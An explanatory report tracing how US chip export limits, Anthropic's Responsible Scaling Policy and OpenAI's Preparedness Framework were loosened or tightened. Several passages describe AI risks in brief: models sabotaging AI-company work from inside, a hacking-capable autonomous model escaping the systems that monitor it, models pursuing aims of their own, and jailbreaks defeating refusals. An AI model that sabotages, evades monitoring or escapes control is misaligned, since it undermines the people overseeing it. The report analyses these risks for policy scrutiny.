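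Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China, despite US approvals. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in February that Nvidia had sold none there. In May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but held back on guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July, Kessler still described shipments as "very few", according to South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*.

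Deliveries picked up after that. For the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. That was about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November, the company said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* notes that Nvidia gave no reason.

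According to a Reuters report published by CNA, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong that November, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would be only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the usual price. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

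By late 2026, the decision had added much less compute to China than the approvals suggest. For much of the year, Beijing rather than Washington was holding the chips back, and Beijing could release many of them quickly if it changed its mind.

### Renting chips abroad

The limits on selling chips to Chinese companies did not clearly cover renting, and many of these companies used restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security had once advised that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

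In November 2026 the government introduced a rule requiring companies to get a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). About 750 H200 chips would reach that limit. Running for a year at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold.

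National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the bureau now interprets its 2023 rule as having always covered such rentals. Reinterpreting a rule can evidently tighten a limit as well as loosen it. In either case, people who relied on the old interpretation have no dated text showing when it changed.

### What left a public record

The changes of October 2022, October 2023 and January 2026 are all in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, where anyone can compare the texts. The bureau invited comments when it published the 2023 tightening. The 2026 loosening got less scrutiny in this respect than the limit it relaxed, because the bureau issued it as a final rule with no comment period before or after, as export control law allows.

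The four most important decisions concerned particular companies' products, and the government did not begin any of them by publishing a rule with its reasons. Outsiders learned of the H20 licence requirement from Nvidia's filing, of its reversal from a company announcement, and of the 15% share from the press and the president. They learned of the H200 decision from a social media post, more than five weeks before a legal text appeared.

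Individual licences are normally confidential. The bureau gave Congress a list of H200 applications, but the public did not see the figures until 19 November 2026, at least six months after the approvals. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released them that day using a power under the Export Control Reform Act. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the act's history.

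The conditions attached to a licence can also loosen without any change to the published rule. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a Semafor report on the drafting of the H200 conditions. Officials wanted sellers to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia pressed them to raise the threshold to tens of thousands. Teter reportedly told officials on a call in January that Trump wanted the process "to go fast". The bureau replied that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies and that four departments sign off on the final version. Both accounts may be true, but a tenfold increase in the vetting threshold would be a large change, and it would not appear in the Federal Register.

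A bill Mast proposed in December 2025 would require the government to notify Congress before allowing adversaries to buy chips at least as capable as the H20, and would give lawmakers 30 days to respond, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that his committee approved the bill 42 to 2 the following month, despite White House opposition.

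## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic can loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy without approval from a legislature or regulator. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up as an independent check on the company. Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, so changes to Anthropic's policy may well influence theirs.

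The policy commits Anthropic to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and recording the differences in a changelog. As of May 2026, Anthropic's web page of past versions also had marked-up copies showing the changes in Versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not in Versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the policy the most.

### Versions 2.0 and 2.1

Under the first version, a model that could copy itself to new computers and keep itself running without human help automatically needed the ASL-3 protections. Version 2.0, from October 2024, turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought these abilities, at the level first chosen, called for ASL-3. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

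Version 2.0 also replaced fixed tests with an overall argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. This puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, as it did with Opus 4. But outsiders can check a score on a fixed test more easily than a judgment about how far a model is from a threshold, and the board no longer had to approve the tests in advance.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six after missing a deadline. At the same time, it admitted three other shortfalls and dealt with two of them by changing the policy's text. First, it had swapped the tasks in one test without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether an update was required. The new version removed that ambiguity. Second, it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin in compute that the policy called for between current models and a threshold.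 The new version asked for informal estimates instead. Third, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, and Anthropic began tracking such gaps. The company judged that none of this had put safety at much risk. That may be true, but Anthropic should expect some suspicion when it responds to its own breaches by relaxing the rules.

In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would show a model getting close to ASL-4. The change came 52 days before it released Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, and it added a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes.

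Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the dropped promise on the day Opus 4 came out. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying the company had a defined process for changing them. Anthropic later added that it had defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered the warning tests, which were still missing.

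Anthropic had disclosed the change, but only careful readers would have noticed. In the changelog inside the policy, the company states plainly that it decided not to keep the promise. In the shorter entry on its website, it mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced. This fits Zhu's suggestion that changelog writers care more about additions than removals.

### Version 2.2 and the release of Claude Opus 4

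Until 14 May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard, which guards against theft of a model's weights, covered theft by all insiders except "highly sophisticated" ones working under a state's control. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated" insider, including any employee who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic made the change in a footnote and called it a minor revision.

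Two capability thresholds required this standard, and Anthropic gave a reason for each. The weapons threshold concerned many novices getting hold of a model without its safeguards. That is more likely to happen through a "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft, and the few employees able to steal the weights add little to the risk. The other threshold concerned a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. The main danger there was that the model would sabotage Anthropic's work from inside, which it could do without being stolen.

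Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, publicly objected the day after the launch, doubting that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights or how many people could access one. If the phrase covered everyone who works with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it could exempt a large share of the technical staff.

He also argued that the exemption weakened protection against outsiders. Organised criminals commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account, which would let them steal anything that employee could. The old standard also gave staff a simple way to check the company's security, by asking themselves how they would steal the weights. If the standard no longer has to stop them, their answer is much weaker evidence of whether Anthropic meets it.

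Greenblatt was partly sympathetic to Anthropic's two reasons. He accepted that theft might matter little for the weapons threshold, although someone could steal a model for its commercial value and the copy could then spread. He was much less persuaded about AI research, because a less scrupulous thief could use the stolen model to speed up its own work. The ASL-3 standard also had to last until a model reached the next threshold, when the weights would be worth far more to a foreign government. I would add that the two reasons explain why a weaker standard might be acceptable, but not why Anthropic needed one that week.

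The timing led Greenblatt to a more serious suspicion. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 security as soon as it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed it. If its security already met the old standard, it had little reason to lower the standard days before the launch. So Anthropic might have been in breach of its own policy until it changed the text. He allowed for three explanations under which it was not:

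- Anthropic met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up, and relaxed the standard so that it could stop using them.
- A late security review, which the policy did not require, found a weakness, and Anthropic put temporary restrictions in place until the text changed.
- Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, since it would mean that the company had made the decision in the last eight days before release.

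Outsiders could not choose between these explanations without knowing when Anthropic made its decision about Opus 4 and how good its security was then. Greenblatt thought the immediate danger was small and that other companies had weaker commitments, and he credited Anthropic for publishing the change with reasons. Version 2.2 does fairly well on the tests of approval and publication. But it weakened the requirements for a particular model just before that model's launch, and the published reasons do not mention the launch.

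### Version 3.0 and the commitment to pause

Version 2.2 still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that language.

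The old commitment had an exception. Williams and Freund recount that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the commitment to be unconditional.

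Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models and its influence on policy. A pause by one company could therefore leave everyone less safe.

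In a post published the same day, Anthropic described three developments that had made the old policy hard to sustain:

- Its tests had become inconclusive. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
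- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described a security level meant to stop the most capable states, and judged that nobody could currently reach it.

Anthropic also said that it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have betrayed the policy's intent. This counts in its favour, because a quiet redefinition would have been much harder to notice.

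One weakness of the collective action argument is that every leading developer can use it. If each continues because the others would, nobody pauses, and each can truthfully say that stopping alone would not have helped. The argument is also based on the assumption that competitors' behaviour is fixed. Williams and Freund point out that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments or other companies to act.

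### When Anthropic would still delay

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, for a model that helps create novel chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends security strong enough to resist even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

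The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. It defines this as a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. Neither commitment applies to a model that crosses only a weapons threshold.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
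| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close behind and cannot show that it has contained the risk | No commitment to delay |

The third row is not in the policy, but it follows from the other two and describes the situation that people worried about a race fear most. Uncertainty also favours continuing, because the first two rows require clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. Anthropic separately promises to match a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is similar, but this promise does not require any delay.

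Version 3.1 (April 2026) added that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. The company had always had that freedom, so the addition did not restore the commitment.

### An assessment from GovAI

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, first reacted negatively to Version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which it believed would harm safety. It could keep the commitment and rely on the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third option because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

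They also found improvements. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its own staff use, and must explain why it considers the remaining risk justified. If its case depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals, and it kept all its existing protections.

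They worried that other companies would cite the change to justify weakening their own commitments without adding any transparency, and that Anthropic was still largely evaluating its own work. They suggested that Anthropic could at least have promised a minimum level of staffing for safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They also noticed that Anthropic had dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

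Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, was more critical of the rewrite. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that he listed it among several decisions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying a model called Mythos. Calvin also objected to Anthropic's use of a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53. He described the framework as weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and said it had no binding rules on models used inside the company. If SB 53 makes only the framework enforceable, Anthropic could weaken the Responsible Scaling Policy without changing what the state can enforce.

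### The missing discussion of Mythos

Version 3.0 replaced part of the old commitment with reporting duties, and a dispute over those duties began within weeks. Anthropic started using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect, and then gave access to a small group of outside companies. On 7 April it announced the model publicly, said that more than 40 further organisations had access, and published an analysis of the risk that the model might act against its developers' intentions.

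When Anthropic "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, the policy required it to publish a discussion of the new model's risks. The policy also required a discussion within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke the first rule and may have broken the second.

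The argument about public deployment relies on Anthropic's system card. In it, Anthropic cited the rule about releases to explain why it was publishing the risk analysis in April, although Mythos was still not available to everyone. If giving the model to selected organisations counted as public deployment then, it is hard to see why giving it to the launch partners weeks earlier did not. Those partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose software much of the world uses.

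Defenders replied that "public" naturally means anyone can use the model. On that reading, Anthropic had no duty to publish in April either, and the passage in the system card may have been left over from an earlier plan for a general release. This reading is plausible, but it would let Anthropic give a model to dozens of companies without triggering either reporting rule, because the use would be neither internal nor public.

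The 30-day argument is less conclusive because the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that a model poses significant additional risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. If Anthropic had made it for Mythos on the first day, the deadline would have been about 25 March, nearly two weeks before it published. Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could mean significant or not. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly.

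According to the critique, the delay itself mattered little for safety, but it raised the concern that a company that cannot reliably follow a simple checklist will struggle with harder judgments. Anthropic refined these reporting rules in Version 3.3, which makes it clearer that the comparison with earlier models is what counts. The policy still does not define public deployment, and the 30 days still start when Anthropic makes a determination, which it can do at any time.

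### More power for the trust, and other tightening

Several revisions strengthened oversight. Version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the trust about reviewers, and had to arrange a review only if a report covered a highly capable model and left out information that outsiders needed to judge the risk. Version 3.2 also formally required regular briefings for the trust.

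This matters because a company that picks its own reviewers can avoid the strict ones. But reviewers have 30 days to comment after they receive a report, so the company may make its decision before the review is finished. The trust also can only advise on changes to the policy and cannot block them. In May 2025, Obsolete noted that the trust had been due to appoint three of five directors by the previous November, but that Anthropic's website still listed only four directors.

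In February 2026 Anthropic gave employees more ways to report possible breaches, under an internal policy it published the following month. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 8 July, required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, at least in general terms. It also reduced the number of staff who must see an unredacted report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said that some information had become too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew. This is a sensible security measure, but it leaves fewer people who could notice if a public report was misleading.

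Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also records changes to the company's non-binding goals, and keeps the original text and target date of each goal the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal was for Anthropic to be at least as good at finding ways round its own safeguards as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic reported finishing this in October 2026, almost three months early. Readers can compare the result with the goal's original wording, which they cannot do for some of Anthropic's binding commitments.

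### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in Version 3.3, on 26 May 2026. Two weeks later it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The changes do not all point in the same direction:

| | Version 3.0 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Replaces scarce, world-class expertise through the whole process | Harder to cross |
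| Whom it helps | For example, an expert-backed team with moderate resources | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Possibly easier to cross |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |
| Point of comparison | Not stated | What the team could do with the best AI models of 2023 | Stops the baseline from rising as models improve |

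A model could cross the old threshold but not the new one. Suppose a team was building a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and the model helped with several difficult steps and saved a year of work, but the team still had to recruit a leading specialist for the rest. The model would meet the old description because it significantly helped, but not the new one, because it had not replaced the specialist. Conversely, a model that fully replaced the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

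Anthropic described the change as a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes. It said that its earlier arguments for why models had not crossed the old threshold would also show that they had not crossed the new one. This does not rule out a loosening, because the same would be true if Anthropic had simply raised the threshold. Every model below the old threshold would then also be below the new one. To show that nothing had loosened, Anthropic would have to argue that any model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

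ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, notes that Anthropic made this judgment alone and that outside reviewers might disagree. Anthropic has a reasonable case for more precise wording, since a good textbook could "significantly help." But the new test relies heavily on expert opinion. For a later model, Mythos 5.1, the company's evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing the model's help with chemical weapons.

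Crossing this threshold now has smaller practical consequences than it would have had under Version 2.2. It commits Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats, but not to pause.

### The threshold for automated AI research

The threshold for AI research has changed more often, and more depends on it, because it also decides which models count as highly capable.

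| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2, lower threshold | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| 2.2, upper threshold | A model that can dramatically accelerate effective scaling, the combined progress from more compute and better algorithms |
| 3.0 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | The same doubling, now explicitly of progress in AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
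| 3.4 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of overall progress that plausibly owes much to automation |

Version 3.0 removed the lower threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it but that this was getting harder to rule out. A model that could replace a junior researcher without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic no longer promises to write an "affirmative case" for such a model, arguing that it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own.

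Version 3.0 partly compensated for this by adding a threshold for models that could sabotage important work inside an AI company. Anthropic considered this threshold similar in spirit to the old one and believed that several past models would cross it. The new threshold is therefore easier to reach, but it requires less of Anthropic, which only has to describe the models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk in its reports.

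The April change, in Version 3.1, looks like a detail until one does the arithmetic. In an example that Anthropic gives in Version 3.4, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective scale grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Now suppose that AI makes algorithmic research twice as fast while compute grows as usual:

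3 (compute) × 3² (algorithms) = 27 times

That is only one and a half years of normal progress. To reach 81, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal progress in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not even double the speed of algorithmic progress, because experiments still need chips and time.

A model that doubled researchers' productivity could therefore have crossed the threshold on one reading of Version 3.0, but not under Version 3.1. Anthropic said it had always intended the Version 3.1 test. It wrote on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but its changelog for the policy listed "some substantive changes". Anthropic published Version 3.1 five days before announcing Mythos Preview. It concluded that Mythos had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.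 Mythos showed faster progress than the previous trend, but the company attributed this to causes other than AI-accelerated research.

In July, Anthropic resolved another ambiguity in Version 3.4. The threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace the same, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI.

A model might triple the speed of algorithmic progress during a chip shortage that stops compute from growing. With normal compute growth, it could deliver the full 81-fold progress, so it seems to have the ability that Version 3.0 describes. But it actually delivers 27-fold progress, well short of double the normal rate, so it would not meet the threshold in Version 3.4 unless it could also replace the whole research staff.

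Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which faster progress produces still faster progress, and a steady trend is weaker evidence of that. But the safeguards attached to this threshold are also supposed to protect against thieves, malicious insiders and models with dangerous aims. Those risks depend on what the model can do, and a shortage of chips does not make the model less capable. When the shortage ended, progress could speed up suddenly before the safeguards were in place.

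Some of the wording in Version 3.4 is stricter than in Version 3.0. Anthropic must now count expected doublings as well as observed ones, even if automation is only a plausible cause of them.

### Crossing the research threshold

On 5 November 2026 the research group METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. These figures included models that Anthropic had not released, so nobody could have calculated them from public models alone.

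METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

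Outsiders could not fully check these conclusions because Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this drawback. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

Five days later, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its planned sale of shares, basing the decision on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress.

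The declaration is evidence against the most cynical reading of the earlier changes, that Anthropic would keep rewording the threshold to stay below it. Anthropic could have waited for a model that clearly qualified. However, it made the declaration only after METR's findings were public, and in a document for investors, where a misleading statement carries legal risks that a voluntary policy does not.

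The declaration required Anthropic to delay only if it had clear evidence of a lead over every competitor, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors had contained the risk. Yet on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had pushed back the main training run of its next leading model from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

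Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised its own standards for starting the run. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The pause came nine months after the company dropped its commitment to pause, which supports its claim that it would still act when it saw a need, although Anthropic also decides when the need has passed. Amodei's essay called for a law that would let regulators block training or deployment when they judged the risk unacceptable.

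## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and has rewritten it only once, releasing version 2 in April 2025. In version 2, it promised to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified strong enough safeguards for it. The promise became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra, its next leading model, was at that level in cybersecurity. The company paused some of its work on Astra and continued the rest. Whether it kept the promise depends on how one interprets a single line in a table.

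### What High and Critical require

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It considers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ability is High if it makes an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent.

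| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

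Every model rated High needs stronger security, and those rated High in biology or cybersecurity also need protections against misuse before release. Only the cybersecurity threshold clearly requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objected to this gap. The gap seems most serious for self-improvement, since a model could be doing much of OpenAI's engineering while the company's only clear obligation was to keep it secure.

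When work resumes after a halt at the Critical level, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development as well as after release. OpenAI did not describe these safeguards in version 2, and the examples in its appendix are all for High models. The same critique noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

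### Two levels instead of four

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, both with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

Version 2 dropped the Low and Medium levels. Under the old version, OpenAI could already release a model with High abilities if safeguards brought its score down to Medium, and OpenAI suggested that limiting access to trusted customers might be enough. Fortune (2025) therefore made the change sound larger than it was when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models and had previously ruled out anything above Medium.

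The bigger change was in how OpenAI judges safeguards. In 2023 it planned to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place and see whether the score fell. Version 2 calls this approach "flawed". OpenAI now assesses each safeguard and then judges whether the overall remaining risk is small enough. The criticism has merit, because a model that refuses every test question would get a low score even if a well-known trick defeated its refusals. But outsiders can check a judgment less easily than a score, which is also a drawback of Anthropic's move away from fixed tests.

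OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no practical part in its work. This explanation is strange for Medium, which had been the highest level at which a model could be released.

OpenAI's changelog for version 2 lists twelve key changes, including the removal of the two levels and a lower priority for safety drills. It does not identify several others:

- In 2023 OpenAI planned to test models whenever their effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. In version 2, it chooses a point during development for testing if its forecasts suggest a severe risk.
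- In 2023 it promised that qualified outsiders would audit its evaluations. In version 2, outsiders evaluate a model if OpenAI thinks this is warranted and feasible.
- In 2023 a model that enabled anyone at all to make a known biological or chemical weapon was Critical. In version 2, it is only High.
- In 2023 a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit flaws of every severity in "all software projects". In version 2, "many hardened real-world critical systems" are enough.

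For known weapons, the change replaced a limit on development with a requirement for safeguards. Previously, OpenAI could not develop such a model further unless safeguards reduced its risk to High. Under version 2, it may continue development with High-level security and release the model once it has protections against misuse. In the changelog, OpenAI gives the principle behind this change, that Critical now means a new kind of threat, but does not spell out the consequence.

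The cybersecurity change made the limit stricter, because hardly any model could have met the old description. OpenAI applied the new wording to Astra. Not all of the omitted changes loosened limits, then, which gives some support to Zhu's view that gaps in changelogs need not be deliberate.

### The removal of persuasion

Persuasion was one of four categories in the 2023 text. A model reached High if it was as persuasive as a person who could change opinion across a whole country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in version 2 on the grounds that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations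 of misuse.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI seemed to be leaving persuasion to society and regulators, or to its ordinary usage rules, instead of treating it as a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepted that society has to deal with part of the problem but found the argument for dropping persuasion as a category unconvincing.

Usage rules limit what customers may do with a finished model, so they do not replace what OpenAI removed. The 2023 text could have stopped OpenAI from developing an extremely persuasive model at all. Nothing in version 2 would prevent that unless the model also reached Critical in another category.

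### When a rival releases first

OpenAI added a clause to version 2 that lets it lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It set four conditions:

1. OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened.
2. It judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
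4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Because OpenAI must announce the change, this is a fairly open form of loosening. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the other conditions, and the minimum it must maintain depends on how its least careful rival behaves. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards rated 2. OpenAI could then lower its own to 3 if it judged that this would add little to the overall risk. That judgment is easier to reach when the rival's protections are worse, because people who want to misuse such a model can already use the rival's. If several developers reasoned this way, each could be right that it added little risk, but together they could leave the world with many poorly protected models.

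A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary release decision without having to say so publicly, because the framework requires a public acknowledgement only when OpenAI formally adjusts its requirements.

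### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards against misalignment in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If so, the company might also have violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

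OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model had high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card.

Version 2 has a table with separate columns for thresholds, risks and safeguards. The disputed words are in the risk column, where OpenAI explains how a model that is both skilled at hacking and highly autonomous could escape the systems that constrain and monitor it. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment but doesn't mention autonomy.

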